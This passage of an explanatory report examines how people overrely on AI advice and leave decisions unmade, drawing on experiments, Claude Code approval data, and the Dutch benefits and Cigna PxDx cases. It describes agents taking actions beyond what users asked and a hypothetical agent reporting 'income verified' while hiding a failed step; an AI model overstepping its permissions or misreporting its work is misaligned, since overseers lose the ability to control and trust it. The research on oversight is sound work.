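Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduce overreliance under some conditions, and they object to the conclusion that explanations never do. They see overreliance as a choice about effort. If reading an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, people may ignore it and accept the AI's answer. In their maze experiments, the difficulty of the explanation affected how often people accepted wrong answers.

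The rule for when a check pays gives the same result. In the earlier example, a £20 check paid only if the officer believed that more than four recommendations in 100 were wrong. If the software pointed her to the two payslips it had compared, the check might cost £5, and it would pay if she believed that more than one in 100 were wrong. An explanation can also discourage checking. If she finds it convincing, she may lower her estimate of how often the software is wrong, and then even a £5 check will seem unnecessary.

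Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld similarly argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024) that an explanation helps only to the extent that a person can use it to verify the answer, and that few explanations allow this. A person can verify a route drawn through a maze by following it to see whether it hits a wall. Nobody can verify in this way that a defendant will miss a court date, because the date has not arrived yet. This may be why seeing all seven of a model's weights did not help in the recidivism tasks. Some of the officer's questions are more like the maze. For example, she can look up whether a claimant reported a second job.

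Citing sources does not ensure that people will read them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* summarises an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) in which explanations alone increased reliance on a language model's answers, both right and wrong. People overrelied less when answers came with sources, or when the explanations of wrong answers were visibly inconsistent. They clicked on one or more of the sources only 22 to 28 per cent of the time, according to Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) in *Show me the evidence*. The links may have worked partly by appearing credible, which would help less if the model cited a respectable source that did not support its answer.

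In an experiment by Warren and colleagues, 208 people saw eight factual claims. Each claim came with a language model's verdict, a percentage for its certainty and, on the same screen, two documents of evidence that people could open with a click. One group also received an explanation of the verdict, and another received an explanation of why the model was certain or uncertain. People then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

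This time, 64 per cent of people opened both evidence documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Participants used 73.4 per cent of the right verdicts and 35.7 per cent of the wrong ones. Neither kind of explanation significantly changed these rates.

| | Wrong verdicts used (per cent) | People who opened every document (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 35.5 | 83 |
| Explanation of the verdict | 39.5 | 57 |
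| Explanation of the uncertainty | 32.1 | 55 |

People who had an explanation were less likely to open all the evidence. This did no measurable harm with two short documents, and some participants said they had found errors by comparing the explanation with the documents. An officer with a 40-page file might save much more time by reading only the explanation, but she would miss any page that contradicted it.

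The experiment is encouraging about people's willingness to check, but it does not show that access to evidence reduced overreliance, because every group had that access. Choosing "Do more research" is also easier than rejecting a verdict, and an officer with a queue of cases may not have that option. The researchers told participants that the documents were reasonably reliable, so nobody had to assess the sources. Some people tried to anyway, and treated statistics as a sign of reliability.

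The model's certainty figure also influenced people, who used 62.6 per cent of its verdicts when the figure was above 50 per cent and 46.5 per cent when it was below. Warren and colleagues had selected the claims so that high-certainty verdicts were wrong as often as low-certainty ones. A certainty figure can help the officer only if it is lower for the claims the software gets wrong. If the developers tested this only on familiar claims, she can't assume it will be true of the fruit picker's claim.

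### Transparency in real time

The National Academies committee is more hopeful about information that people receive while a system is working. It divides AI transparency into two parts. Display transparency gives people a real-time understanding of what the system is doing, including its goals, plans and likely next actions. Explainability gives them the reasons for an action or recommendation, usually afterward. For example, a navigation screen that shows a ship's planned course and current position provides display transparency, while a report on why the system chose that course provides explainability.

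MYCIN, an early expert system, could list the rules it had applied, which improved people's trust and their insight into its reasoning. But the committee notes that such explanations tend to contain more than people want to know, or reasoning they can't follow. In fast-moving work, people have no time to read them, so the committee expects explanations to help mainly by improving people's understanding of the system for the next time they use it, while decisions in the moment depend on the display. When people have time to read, as a benefits officer sometimes does, the committee thinks both the explanation and the display may affect the decision directly.

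Its evidence for display transparency includes a 2016 experiment by Mercado and colleagues, in which people could use or reject an AI agent's recommendations. When the display added the agent's reasoning, correct use of the recommendations rose by 11 per cent and correct rejection by 12 per cent. When it also added the agent's uncertainty, correct use rose by a further 2 per cent and correct rejection by a further 14 per cent. Unlike the people judging car prices, these people became better at telling good recommendations from bad.

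The prepublication copy of the National Academies report lists about ten studies in which transparent displays improved performance or people's oversight of automation. In other studies it lists, the displays improved people's awareness of the situation or matched their trust more closely to the system's reliability. The report also cites a review of 15 studies that found significant support for using transparency to help people who have lost track of what automation is doing.

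This conflicts with the newer experiments less than it may seem to. The reasoning that Mercado and colleagues displayed was itself a kind of explanation, so the committee's two categories overlap. What the information is called matters less than whether people can compare it with something else they know. For example, an operator can compare a vehicle's planned route with a map, but a buyer who reads that a car "appears well maintained" gets only someone else's opinion of photographs the buyer already had.

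The committee could not say which kinds of information were most valuable, because the studies it reviewed displayed very different kinds. Showing uncertainty improved trust in some experiments but not in others, and some people did worse when they received too much information. The committee also reports a view that people in demanding military work will be too busy to evaluate an AI in real time, and should instead learn about it beforehand in training and planning, or afterwards when they review what happened.

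Transparency is more important in unfamiliar cases. The committee points out that people will find it hard to keep an accurate picture of a system that goes on learning or is used in situations it was not trained for. It asks for research into displays that would warn people when an AI is near the limits of its abilities, especially when the AI cannot detect this itself. Liu and colleagues similarly propose telling people how closely a case resembles the training data, although they did not test this. For the fruit picker's claim, a note that the software's training data included almost no seasonal workers might be more useful to the officer than a list of reasons for the score of 82. She could not tell from the note whether the score was wrong, but she would know to check the claim.

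## How people leave important decisions unmade

Even an officer who has been warned to check the fruit picker's claim could leave the decision unmade. She might press "accept" without judging the recommendation. She might choose between "pay" and "suspend" because the screen offers only those two, and never think of writing to the farm. If the software had not supplied an answer, she might have set the claim aside as too unclear to decide. Or she might have told an AI agent months ago to suspend every claim that scores above 80, and would never see this one.

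Researchers have rarely measured directly whether people leave decisions unmade. Most of the evidence is about behaviour that makes this likely, such as approving dangerous requests or no longer saying "I don't know".

### Approving without judging

The best figures on approval come from software development, where AI agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 97 per cent of these requests. That alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the requests are probably harmless.

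Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study and replaced one routine request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, and about 5 per cent of those that came after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes this kind of decline to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But fatigue explains only part of the result, because the testers approved roughly 83 per cent of the dangerous commands even early on. They worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, so they may have cared less than usual. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automated check that replaces most approval requests and blocked 89 per cent of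 the same commands.

People may also approve a request because they can't tell what it would do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 incident reports, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the file contains, which even a careful reader can't determine from the request.

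Users object when they understand what an agent is proposing. Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of its requests for permission. Plans may need correcting more often, but these users don't approve everything. The benefits officer might likewise accept a score of 82 without thinking, yet object at once if asked whether to treat three months without wages as unreported income.

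Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the usual design of agents makes careless approval hard to avoid. A user has to supervise the agent while pursuing her own goal. To judge a request for approval properly, she would need to assess the step as an expert would, foresee its consequences and keep track of the agent's plan and earlier actions. Meanwhile, the agent produces material faster than she can read it. The work also waits for her approval, so every pause to think delays what she wants done.

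Careless approvals could also make later agents harder to supervise. Developers often treat approval as a sign of success and may use it in training. If tired users approve plans because the summaries sound confident and are easy to skim, training could produce more such summaries, which people would approve with even less thought.

Mitchell and colleagues present this training loop as a possibility, in a position paper with no experiment of its own. One objection they answer is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for users to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise actions while a plan is already under way. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these would help, but don't accept that any display can cure the tiredness of a long session. A third is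 that well-aligned agents won't need supervision. They reply that nobody has yet demonstrated such agents, and that training on the approval of tired users is a poor way to produce them.

The reply about search engines seems hasty. People can adapt to agents by changing how they supervise them, and there is some evidence that experienced users do.

### Choosing from the options on the screen

A person can think carefully about the options in front of her and never consider a better one. According to the National Academies committee, whether a person or an AI generates the options significantly affects the quality of a decision. The helicopter study it describes is a good example. The committee cites a 2021 workshop paper, and *Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight* (Friesen, Borst and colleagues, 2022) gives a full account of what appears to be the same experiment.

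Eight pilots flew a simulated helicopter to a series of targets, avoiding bad weather and keeping the route as short as they could. Each pilot used three displays. One was a plain map of the helicopter, the targets and the weather. Another added a single suggested route. The third marked all the safe places to turn and showed how much distance each would add, but left the choice to the pilot.

The software considered only routes with one turn, and the researchers created two situations that it could not handle. In one, the shortest route ran through a gap between two areas of bad weather and needed two turns. In the other, a new area of bad weather appeared on the map, but the software ignored it when calculating routes.

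| Pilots who chose the best route (out of 8) | Plain map | One suggested route | Safe turning points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between two areas of bad weather | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| New area of bad weather | 6 | 4 | 7 |

All eight pilots flew through the gap when they had only the map, but six of them flew around when the map also showed a suggested route. The gap was still visible, but the suggestion seems to have led most of them to stop looking for a route before they noticed it. Friesen and colleagues report that most pilots did not realize they had chosen a worse route, although one asked during the flight, "Why did I fly this way around?"

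When the new weather appeared, the suggested route ran straight through it, so everyone could see that the route was wrong. Half the pilots still went in the direction it suggested and added a detour. They had rejected the route but apparently had not reconsidered whether to go left or right. Similarly, an officer given a draft letter telling a claimant that her payment has stopped might rewrite every sentence without asking whether to stop the payment at all.

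Pilots chose the best route 14 times out of 16 both with the display of safe turning points and with the plain map. The committee doesn't mention this when it describes how the display helped. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a single suggestion harms decisions than that showing alternatives improves them. An officer might need only the claimant's documents, without a list of options.

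The suggested route helped when the software could handle the situation. On the course without new weather, pilots never overestimated how far their fuel would take them when they had the suggested route, but did so four times with the plain map and five times with the safe turning points. The study had only eight pilots, so chance could also explain the differences in the new-weather case.

The pilots preferred the display with the suggested route, even when new weather had made the suggestion plainly wrong. Friesen concludes in *Understanding the Use of Automation in Helicopters* that such advice, whatever its quality, gives an illusion of better support.

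### Losing "I don't know"

Sometimes the best decision is to wait. The officer can ask for more documents, and someone who doesn't know the answer to a question can admit it. Shaw and Nave's experiments on cognitive surrender counted only right and wrong answers, so they did not measure whether people admitted they didn't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro measured this in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*.

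In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six hard questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always decline to answer. Some also had advice from an AI, and the researchers had chosen questions that it almost always got wrong.

| Questions people declined to answer (per cent) | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1a, live AI | 36 | 6 |
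| Study 1b, stored wrong answers | 44 | 3 |
| Study 2, no payment | 17 | 1 |
| Study 2, payment | 21 | 2 |
| Study 3, no payment | 32 | 2 |
| Study 3, payment with reminders | 41 | 8 |
| Study 4, unrequested advice, no payment | 35 | 1 |
| Study 4, unrequested advice, payment with reminders | 39 | 7 |

In the first four experiments, people chose whether to consult the AI. In Study 4, the advice appeared automatically, as the officer's risk score does, and people declined less often, by about the same amount as in the earlier experiments.

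Study 2 also measured confidence, which averaged 29.6 out of 100 among unpaid participants without AI and 75.9 among those with it. Yet in the unpaid conditions of Studies 2 to 4, people got 27.5 per cent of the questions right without AI and only 9.2 per cent with it. So the advice must have not only supplied answers where people had none, but also led them to give wrong answers to questions they would otherwise have got right.

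Payment helped only a little, making people consult the AI somewhat less often and raising their accuracy from 11 to 16 per cent. People in the paid conditions earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In Study 3, those with AI declined 8 per cent of the questions, got 16 per cent right and got 76 per cent wrong. At those rates, a person would lose about 36 cents over the six questions. People without AI would lose about 3 cents, and anyone who declined every question would lose nothing.

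Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was wrong. But the participants did not know this. Under this payment rule, anyone who believed the AI was right more than half the time had good reason to answer. The researchers did not test a reliable adviser. With one, people ought to say "I don't know" less often. The important question is whether they would still say it when the adviser was unreliable.

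The choice of model matters too. The researchers tried several newer models, which all failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. The researchers also counted blank answers and random typing as declining, so some people who "declined" without AI may just have lost interest.

Declining to answer a question about a film does no harm, but an officer who asks for another document before deciding a claim may keep the claimant waiting for her rent money. The officer therefore has a defensible reason to act on whatever answer she has, and if software scores every claim, she always has an answer.

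### Handing over personal decisions

People also take advice from chatbots on choices that no agency supervises, such as whether to leave a partner. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers worked for Anthropic.

The researchers call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. A conversation rarely reveals what someone values, so they mostly measured the potential for each of these three problems. A language model rated that potential in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe.

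The ratings for value judgements and actions are the most relevant to unmade decisions. Asking "should I send this now?" shows mild potential for a distorted action, while handing over many decisions in different parts of life shows severe potential. Asking the chatbot "tell me if I'm a good person" shows moderate potential for a distorted value judgement.

In one pattern, users repeatedly asked Claude what to say to a romantic interest. Claude wrote complete messages, including emojis, and told users to wait three or four hours before replying. The users appeared to send these messages with little or no change and came straight back for the next one.

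Severe cases were rare. Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common kind, appearing in 0.076 per cent of conversations. The rates for value judgements and actions were lower, though both were above 0.01 per cent. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

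The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. They found that people had acted against their own values in 0.018 per cent of conversations, or about 270 in the sample. Some had sent a message that Claude drafted and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no such cases for value judgements. People who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it, so the true rates are probably higher.

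These rates are approximate. More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human rating, but on a four-level scale, an error of one level can confuse a moderate case with a severe one. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they did not know what a user did afterwards, or whether she had thought about the matter for a week before asking for a script.

Sharma and colleagues' rates also don't measure how often people leave decisions unmade. If someone sends an AI-drafted message without reading it and it happens to fit her values, she is not disempowered by their definition, even though she never decided what to say.

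In a separate set of rated conversations, users rated those with moderate or severe potential favourably more often than average. This gives some support to Mitchell and colleagues' concern that training on approval can reward agents for weakening people's judgement. Sharma and colleagues point out that the result could also mean people often want to defer.

### Standing permission

Users of an AI agent can approve a whole class of actions once instead of answering repeated requests. Anthropic reports that 62 per cent of Claude Code users have run it with permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for terminal commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. In 80 of the 290 incident reports described in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the agent had acted on automatic approval. Some users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session.

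*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners make permission decisions, cites a comparison of five commercial agents by Michael and Roesner. Users often had to choose between burdensome manual approval and automated decisions that they could not inspect or control very well.

Standing permission can cover much more than a person had in mind. Suppose a programmer gets tired of approving the same Python test and tells the agent that it may run anything in Python. A Python program can delete her files or send them to a stranger, so she has now permitted that too, without considering it. Many Claude Code users have rules this broad. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) says that "always allow" settings silently widen what the user trusts.

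People seem reluctant to give permission when they have to think about it in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules.

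The 35 participants who left the decision for later often made it badly. They faced 245 overreaching actions in total, and 148 went ahead. Only 15 of those ran under an "allow" rule, and the participants approved the other 133 when the agent asked.

People in another group, who had to approve every action, blocked 20 percentage points more of the overreach. They answered 18 requests each, while the group with rules answered about 11. Cutting the number of requests therefore doesn't guarantee that people will judge the remaining ones more carefully. The two designs also differed in other ways, and some approvals may have been sensible, since a user can welcome an action she didn't ask for.

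When an agent carries out longer tasks, each approval covers more choices, even if the user has set no standing rules. Suppose the officer approves a plan to "verify income and update the claim". The agent then has to choose which employers to contact, which months to compare and how to treat a gap in earnings. How it treats the gap may determine the outcome of the fruit picker's claim, but the officer sees only the updated file.

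Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people were involved in some way in 87 per cent of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but in 67 per cent on highly complex ones. One likely reason is that approving every step becomes less practical as the steps multiply. The median stretch of work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 per cent grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. In a later customer testimonial, Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer describes an agent that worked from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. and had three sets of code changes ready in the morning. He could review the changes but had not been there for any of the choices that led to them.

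### Delegation and drift

People can deliberately hand over a choice, as when an agency tests its software on one type of claim and then openly lets it decide those claims. The software can also end up deciding them without anyone having chosen that, as officers gradually stop checking its results. Handing over choices is a decision only if someone knew which ones they were giving up and considered keeping them.

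Sharma and colleagues likewise do not regard deference as harmful in itself. Adults sometimes choose to let others direct them, but the potential for harm is greater when people defer without informed consent.

It is hard to tell from usage data whether people have chosen to delegate decisions or drifted into it. Anthropic found that people new to Claude Code let it work without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. This could be drift, but the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic concludes that they had changed how they supervised it, from approving each step to intervening when something went wrong.

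That is plausible, and it is evidence against the idea that experienced users stop paying attention. But not every interruption is supervision, since in 17 per cent of cases people interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust an agent from the start.

Sometimes people make only part of a decision. A programmer who turns off all of an AI agent's permission checks to avoid hundreds of requests has decided to accept a risk. But he has not decided which of his files the agent may delete, and he might have refused if asked about a particular file.

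A default setting can also delegate decisions for people who never considered the matter. In August 2026 Anthropic began making its automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. Users who read the notice and kept the setting chose to delegate the approval of individual actions, but Anthropic made that choice for users who never noticed the change.

Users may well be safer with the check, given how few dangerous commands the human testers caught. But it mainly screens for actions that are destructive, irreversible or outside the user's own systems, so an agent could pass it while making harmless choices that the user would have made differently.

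People who delegate decisions to software can fail to reconsider that choice when circumstances change. Suppose an agency approves software in January to decide claims from people with regular wages, and seasonal workers begin to apply in June. If nobody changes the settings, the software will decide their claims too. A manager could point to the January approval, but it did not cover seasonal work, and nobody has since considered whether the software should decide seasonal workers' claims.

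## How it becomes unclear where a decision was made and who made it

Suppose the agency suspends the fruit picker's housing support and she appeals. The tribunal asks who decided to suspend it, and the agency produces a record with a score of 82, an officer's number, the word "accept" and the time 10:42. Other people shaped the outcome before the officer saw the claim, but only the officer appears in the record, so she seems to be the one who decided.

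### One claim from developer to signature

The agency wanted software that could recognise false claims, but it had no list of past claims that were certainly false. It did have a list of payments it had stopped after an investigation, and a developer made the earliest choice by training the software to predict those instead. Some of the people on the list had only missed a deadline, often after losing a job and moving house, so the software learned to treat a gap in wages as a warning sign.

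A manager then set the threshold for suspension. She chose 80 because the software would then flag about 200 claims a month, which was as many as the investigators could handle. At 85 it would have flagged about 120, and the fruit picker's score of 82 would have been too low to be flagged.

When the software scored and ranked the month's claims, it only applied the weights and threshold it had been given, though people may say that "the computer decided" at this point.

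Next, a language model condensed the fruit picker's 40-page file into five lines for the officer. The summary included her three months without wages but left out a letter from the farm confirming that she would be picking again in May. Someone at the agency had chosen the five-line limit, but nobody had decided that the letter was unimportant. The officer read the summary and pressed "accept".

| Step | Who made a choice | What the claim's record contains |
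|---|---|---|
| Target | The developer, who chose to predict stopped payments | Nothing |
| Threshold | The manager, who chose 80 to suit the number of investigators | Nothing, though the minutes of a meeting might mention it |
| Ranking | Nobody | The score of 82 |
| Summary | Nobody chose to leave out the letter | Five lines, with no list of what is missing |
| Signature | The officer, if she weighed the claim | Her number, the time and "accept" |

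The payment might well have continued if the developer had used only proven fraud as the target, if the manager had chosen 85, if the summary had mentioned the letter, or if the officer had opened the file. The tribunal therefore can't find a single moment when the agency decided. It can ask at each step whether anyone considered an alternative. The developer and the manager did, but they were choosing a policy and had never heard of the fruit picker. Only the officer could have decided the fruit picker's case, and the record doesn't show whether the officer did.

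The signature shows only that the officer took formal responsibility, but a reader will assume that she also weighed the evidence. The signature is still useful because it gives the claimant a decision to appeal against and the tribunal someone to question. But if the tribunal questions only the officer, it may never hear about the threshold.

Even with a clearer model, such as the points list imagined earlier, the tribunal could check the addition but still wouldn't know who decided that a three-month gap in wages should count for 40 points. Explanations of a model mostly concern the ranking, a step where nobody chose anything.

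### The Dutch benefits model

The Dutch benefits service, then part of the tax authority, used a "risk classification model" from April 2013 to November 2019. The model selected applications for childcare and rent support for caseworkers to check by hand. It was one part of a larger scandal in which the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents and carers of childcare benefit fraud. The scandal led the Dutch cabinet to resign in January 2021. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) focuses on the model but does not attribute all the harm to it.

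The model was fairly simple. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated it and reported in July 2020 that staff had trained it on examples of correct and incorrect applications. The training produced a scorecard with points for a few dozen indicators, such as the distance between a family's home and the nursery. The points gave each application a risk score between 0 and 1. In principle, caseworkers checked every application above 0.8, then the highest scores below that. The benefits service called the model self-learning because its points changed as staff added new examples.

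Accounts differ slightly on what the caseworkers knew. The regulator found that they could not see which indicators had produced a score. Amnesty International also reports that they had no information about why an application had scored high, which implies that they knew it had. A month after Amnesty's report, the junior finance minister (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021) told parliament that caseworkers knew neither the score nor why a file had been selected. These accounts are compatible if caseworkers knew that the model had selected a file but never saw the score itself.

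The difference matters because a caseworker who doesn't see a score can't anchor on it. She might still be suspicious of a file because someone sent it to her for checking, but that is harder to establish. The Dutch case is therefore weak evidence that caseworkers overrelied on a score, but much better evidence of decision opacity, because many of the choices that affected an applicant came before the caseworker's.

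Some of these choices concerned which indicators to offer the model. Data analysts and enforcement staff made them by drawing on past experience, according to a ministerial letter published by the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of parliament. The model then calculated which indicators best separated correct from incorrect applications. One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff had included it partly because of a fraud case involving Bulgarians, and partly because they had found more errors in applications from people without Dutch nationality. The regulator judged this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022) later told parliament that nationality had also entered the model through another indicator, the age of an applicant's citizen service number.

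Staffing determined how many applications the caseworkers checked. According to the Staatssecretaris van Financiën, when few caseworkers were available, they received only the applications with the highest risk. The same score could lead to a check in one month and an automatic payment in another. Selection also delayed payment before any caseworker opened the file. New applicants had to wait, sometimes for several months, and people who had asked for an increase didn't receive it until the check was over. The caseworker who eventually approved or refused the application had not decided to delay the payment.

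Caseworkers' decisions also shaped the model. Its training examples came first from applications that staff had checked by hand, and later from files the model had selected. The Staatssecretaris acknowledged that the service had wrongly corrected people's benefits when they didn't send in documents, or when it failed to record the documents properly. Such a mistake could presumably become a training example of an incorrect application, though it is unclear how often this happened.

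The benefits service published its own study of these checks, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). The model had selected almost 93,000 applications, and caseworkers had reduced or stopped the benefit in 60 to 70 per cent of them. The researchers compared 1,200 of these files with 1,200 from other checks and found no sign that caseworkers had treated people more harshly after selection by the model. Caseworkers had telephoned the applicant or a third party in 140 of the cases selected by the model, compared with 83 of the others.

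This is evidence against the idea that the score made caseworkers harsher. But the service had also labelled the comparison files high-risk, so the study can't show how caseworkers would have treated an ordinary application. The comparison group for rent support was also unsuitable. The high rate of reductions does not prove that the model was accurate, because the service applied the rules so strictly at the time that a small error could cost someone a large sum.

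Of the 1,200 files that the model had selected, 1,143 contained a caseworker's report on the substance of the application. Almost none of these reports recorded why the caseworker had the file. The researchers did not judge whether the selections or the decisions had been right, and they noted that an earlier analysis had explained why no one could reconstruct the selections.

They also found a choice hidden in a standard letter. By law, the service had to ask for missing documents, send a reminder and wait for the deadline before it could stop a benefit. In some procedures, it stopped the benefit when it sent the reminder. A caseworker following such a procedure would have stopped the payment too early without choosing to.

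Even the minister responsible could not give a full account. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën sent parliament more than 70 documents but could not guarantee the set was complete, because most were working papers that staff had not kept in central archives. The service had evaluated the model's technical operation and yield, but until late 2019 it had thought too little about the model's purpose and overall results. A ministerial answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2022) disclosed that the service had used the risk scores for more than selecting files, which the previous state secretary had not known.

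The problem of selection continued after this model was no longer used. In a 2025 letter to the finance ministry, *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan*, the regulator Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens urged the tax authority to plan how it would test whether its automated selection tools comply with European data protection law.

### Cigna's list

In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, described the PxDx system (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis") used by the American health insurer Cigna. It was even simpler than a scorecard. It listed tests and treatments, with the illnesses for which Cigna would pay for each. The software could check claims against this list without machine learning. When a claim didn't match, the software marked it for denial and sent it to one of the company's doctors to sign.

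According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said, "We literally click and submit," and estimated that 50 denials took ten seconds. One medical director rejected 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken her about 40 hours at that average.

The documents also describe how Cigna made one of the choices behind these denials. In 2014 it was paying every claim for a certain nerve test without review. Officials estimated that adding the test to the list would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, but would also create a "negative customer experience". Cigna added the test after its officials had compared the two options, which a doctor could not do in 1.2 seconds, but a patient who received a denial would have seen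 a doctor's signature on it.

Cigna sent Nick van Terheyden, a physician, a letter refusing to pay for a $350 blood test, saying it was not "medically necessary". The test had confirmed that he had a vitamin D deficiency. When he appealed, another Cigna doctor upheld the denial because he had no previously documented deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test. The list explains only the original denial, because the doctor who handled the appeal gave a reason, though a poor one, that was specific to his case.

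Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews took place after patients had received their treatment. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team built the list, said it identified claims Cigna had a right to deny, and that reviewing each one by hand would add expense.

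Muney's argument has some force, because a doctor who reads the whole file may add little if the rule for a test is sound. But many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer denies it on medical grounds. A letter signed by a doctor also suggests to the patient that they should dispute a medical judgement about their case. If they had known that a list excluded the test, they could have disputed the list.

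Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024), they allege that Cigna's doctors signed denials in batches, that the company didn't disclose how it handled the claims, and that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. According to ProPublica, Cigna estimated that 5 per cent of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so on either figure very few of these decisions are reviewed again.

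In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let claims of breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition continue because Cigna itself requires a doctor to evaluate the need for care, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). But he accepted Cigna's argument that three of the plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PxDx had denied their treatment, as InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports. Plaintiffs in such cases generally face this difficulty, since the insurer holds the records. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* notes that some insurers deny that an algorithm handled the plaintiffs' claims at all, and that this can be difficult to disprove.

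The plaintiffs' account of how Cigna's doctors worked remains an allegation, because the case had not reached trial by 24 August 2026, when the parties filed their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Two named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The parties proposed to argue whether the plaintiffs may represent other patients between October 2026 and March 2027, and the trial was set for 30 November 2027. Georgetown Law's list of filings, *Kisting-Leung et al v. Cigna Corporation et al*, includes an "order of dismissal" from 13 August 2026, but the later filing shows that this did not end the whole case.

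### When the AI writes the report

Dutch caseworkers wrote their own reports, but an AI agent may both do the work and write the only account of it that anyone reads. That account may leave out a problem the agent encountered.

Suppose an agent checking the fruit picker's income cannot open her payslip for May. It relies on the earlier payslips and reports "income verified". Someone should have decided whether to go ahead without the May payslip, but the officer doesn't know there was anything to decide. A full log of the agent's actions might contain the failed attempt, but the officer would have no reason to look for it. Participants in the event-planning experiment also rarely checked an AI's incomplete output.

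### Who is responsible

The officer is the easiest person to blame for the fruit picker's lost payment. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the system and the people who built it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447.

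The idea is a good reason to look beyond the person who signed, but it doesn't make the officer blameless. She bears some of the blame if she had time to open the file and chose not to, but much less if her manager gave her an hour for sixty claims. Blame can also fall on those higher up. The Dutch cabinet resigned over the benefits scandal, and the patients in California are suing Cigna, not its doctors.

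In a moral crumple zone, one person gets too much of the blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different danger in *The responsibility gap* (2004), where nobody deserves the blame. If a machine keeps learning after its release, its makers and users may be unable to predict or control what it does, and it may then be unfair to hold anyone responsible for the result.

The two documented cases don't fit the idea of a gap very well. Cigna's list could do only what people had written into it. The Dutch model learned from examples, but staff supplied those examples and chose its indicators. In both cases, some people could have acted differently, and the difficulty was identifying them. The argument for a gap is stronger for the summary in the fruit picker's case, because nobody intended the language model to omit the farm's letter or could have predicted that it would. Even so, whoever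 let officers rely on five-line summaries can be held responsible for taking that risk.

John Danaher is concerned with legitimacy more than blame. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), he argues that public decisions need a legitimate procedure as well as good results, and that people should be able to take part in the procedure and understand it. Algorithms may improve the results while making it harder for people to participate and to understand. By this argument, an agency could not answer the fruit picker's complaint just by proving that its software is accurate.

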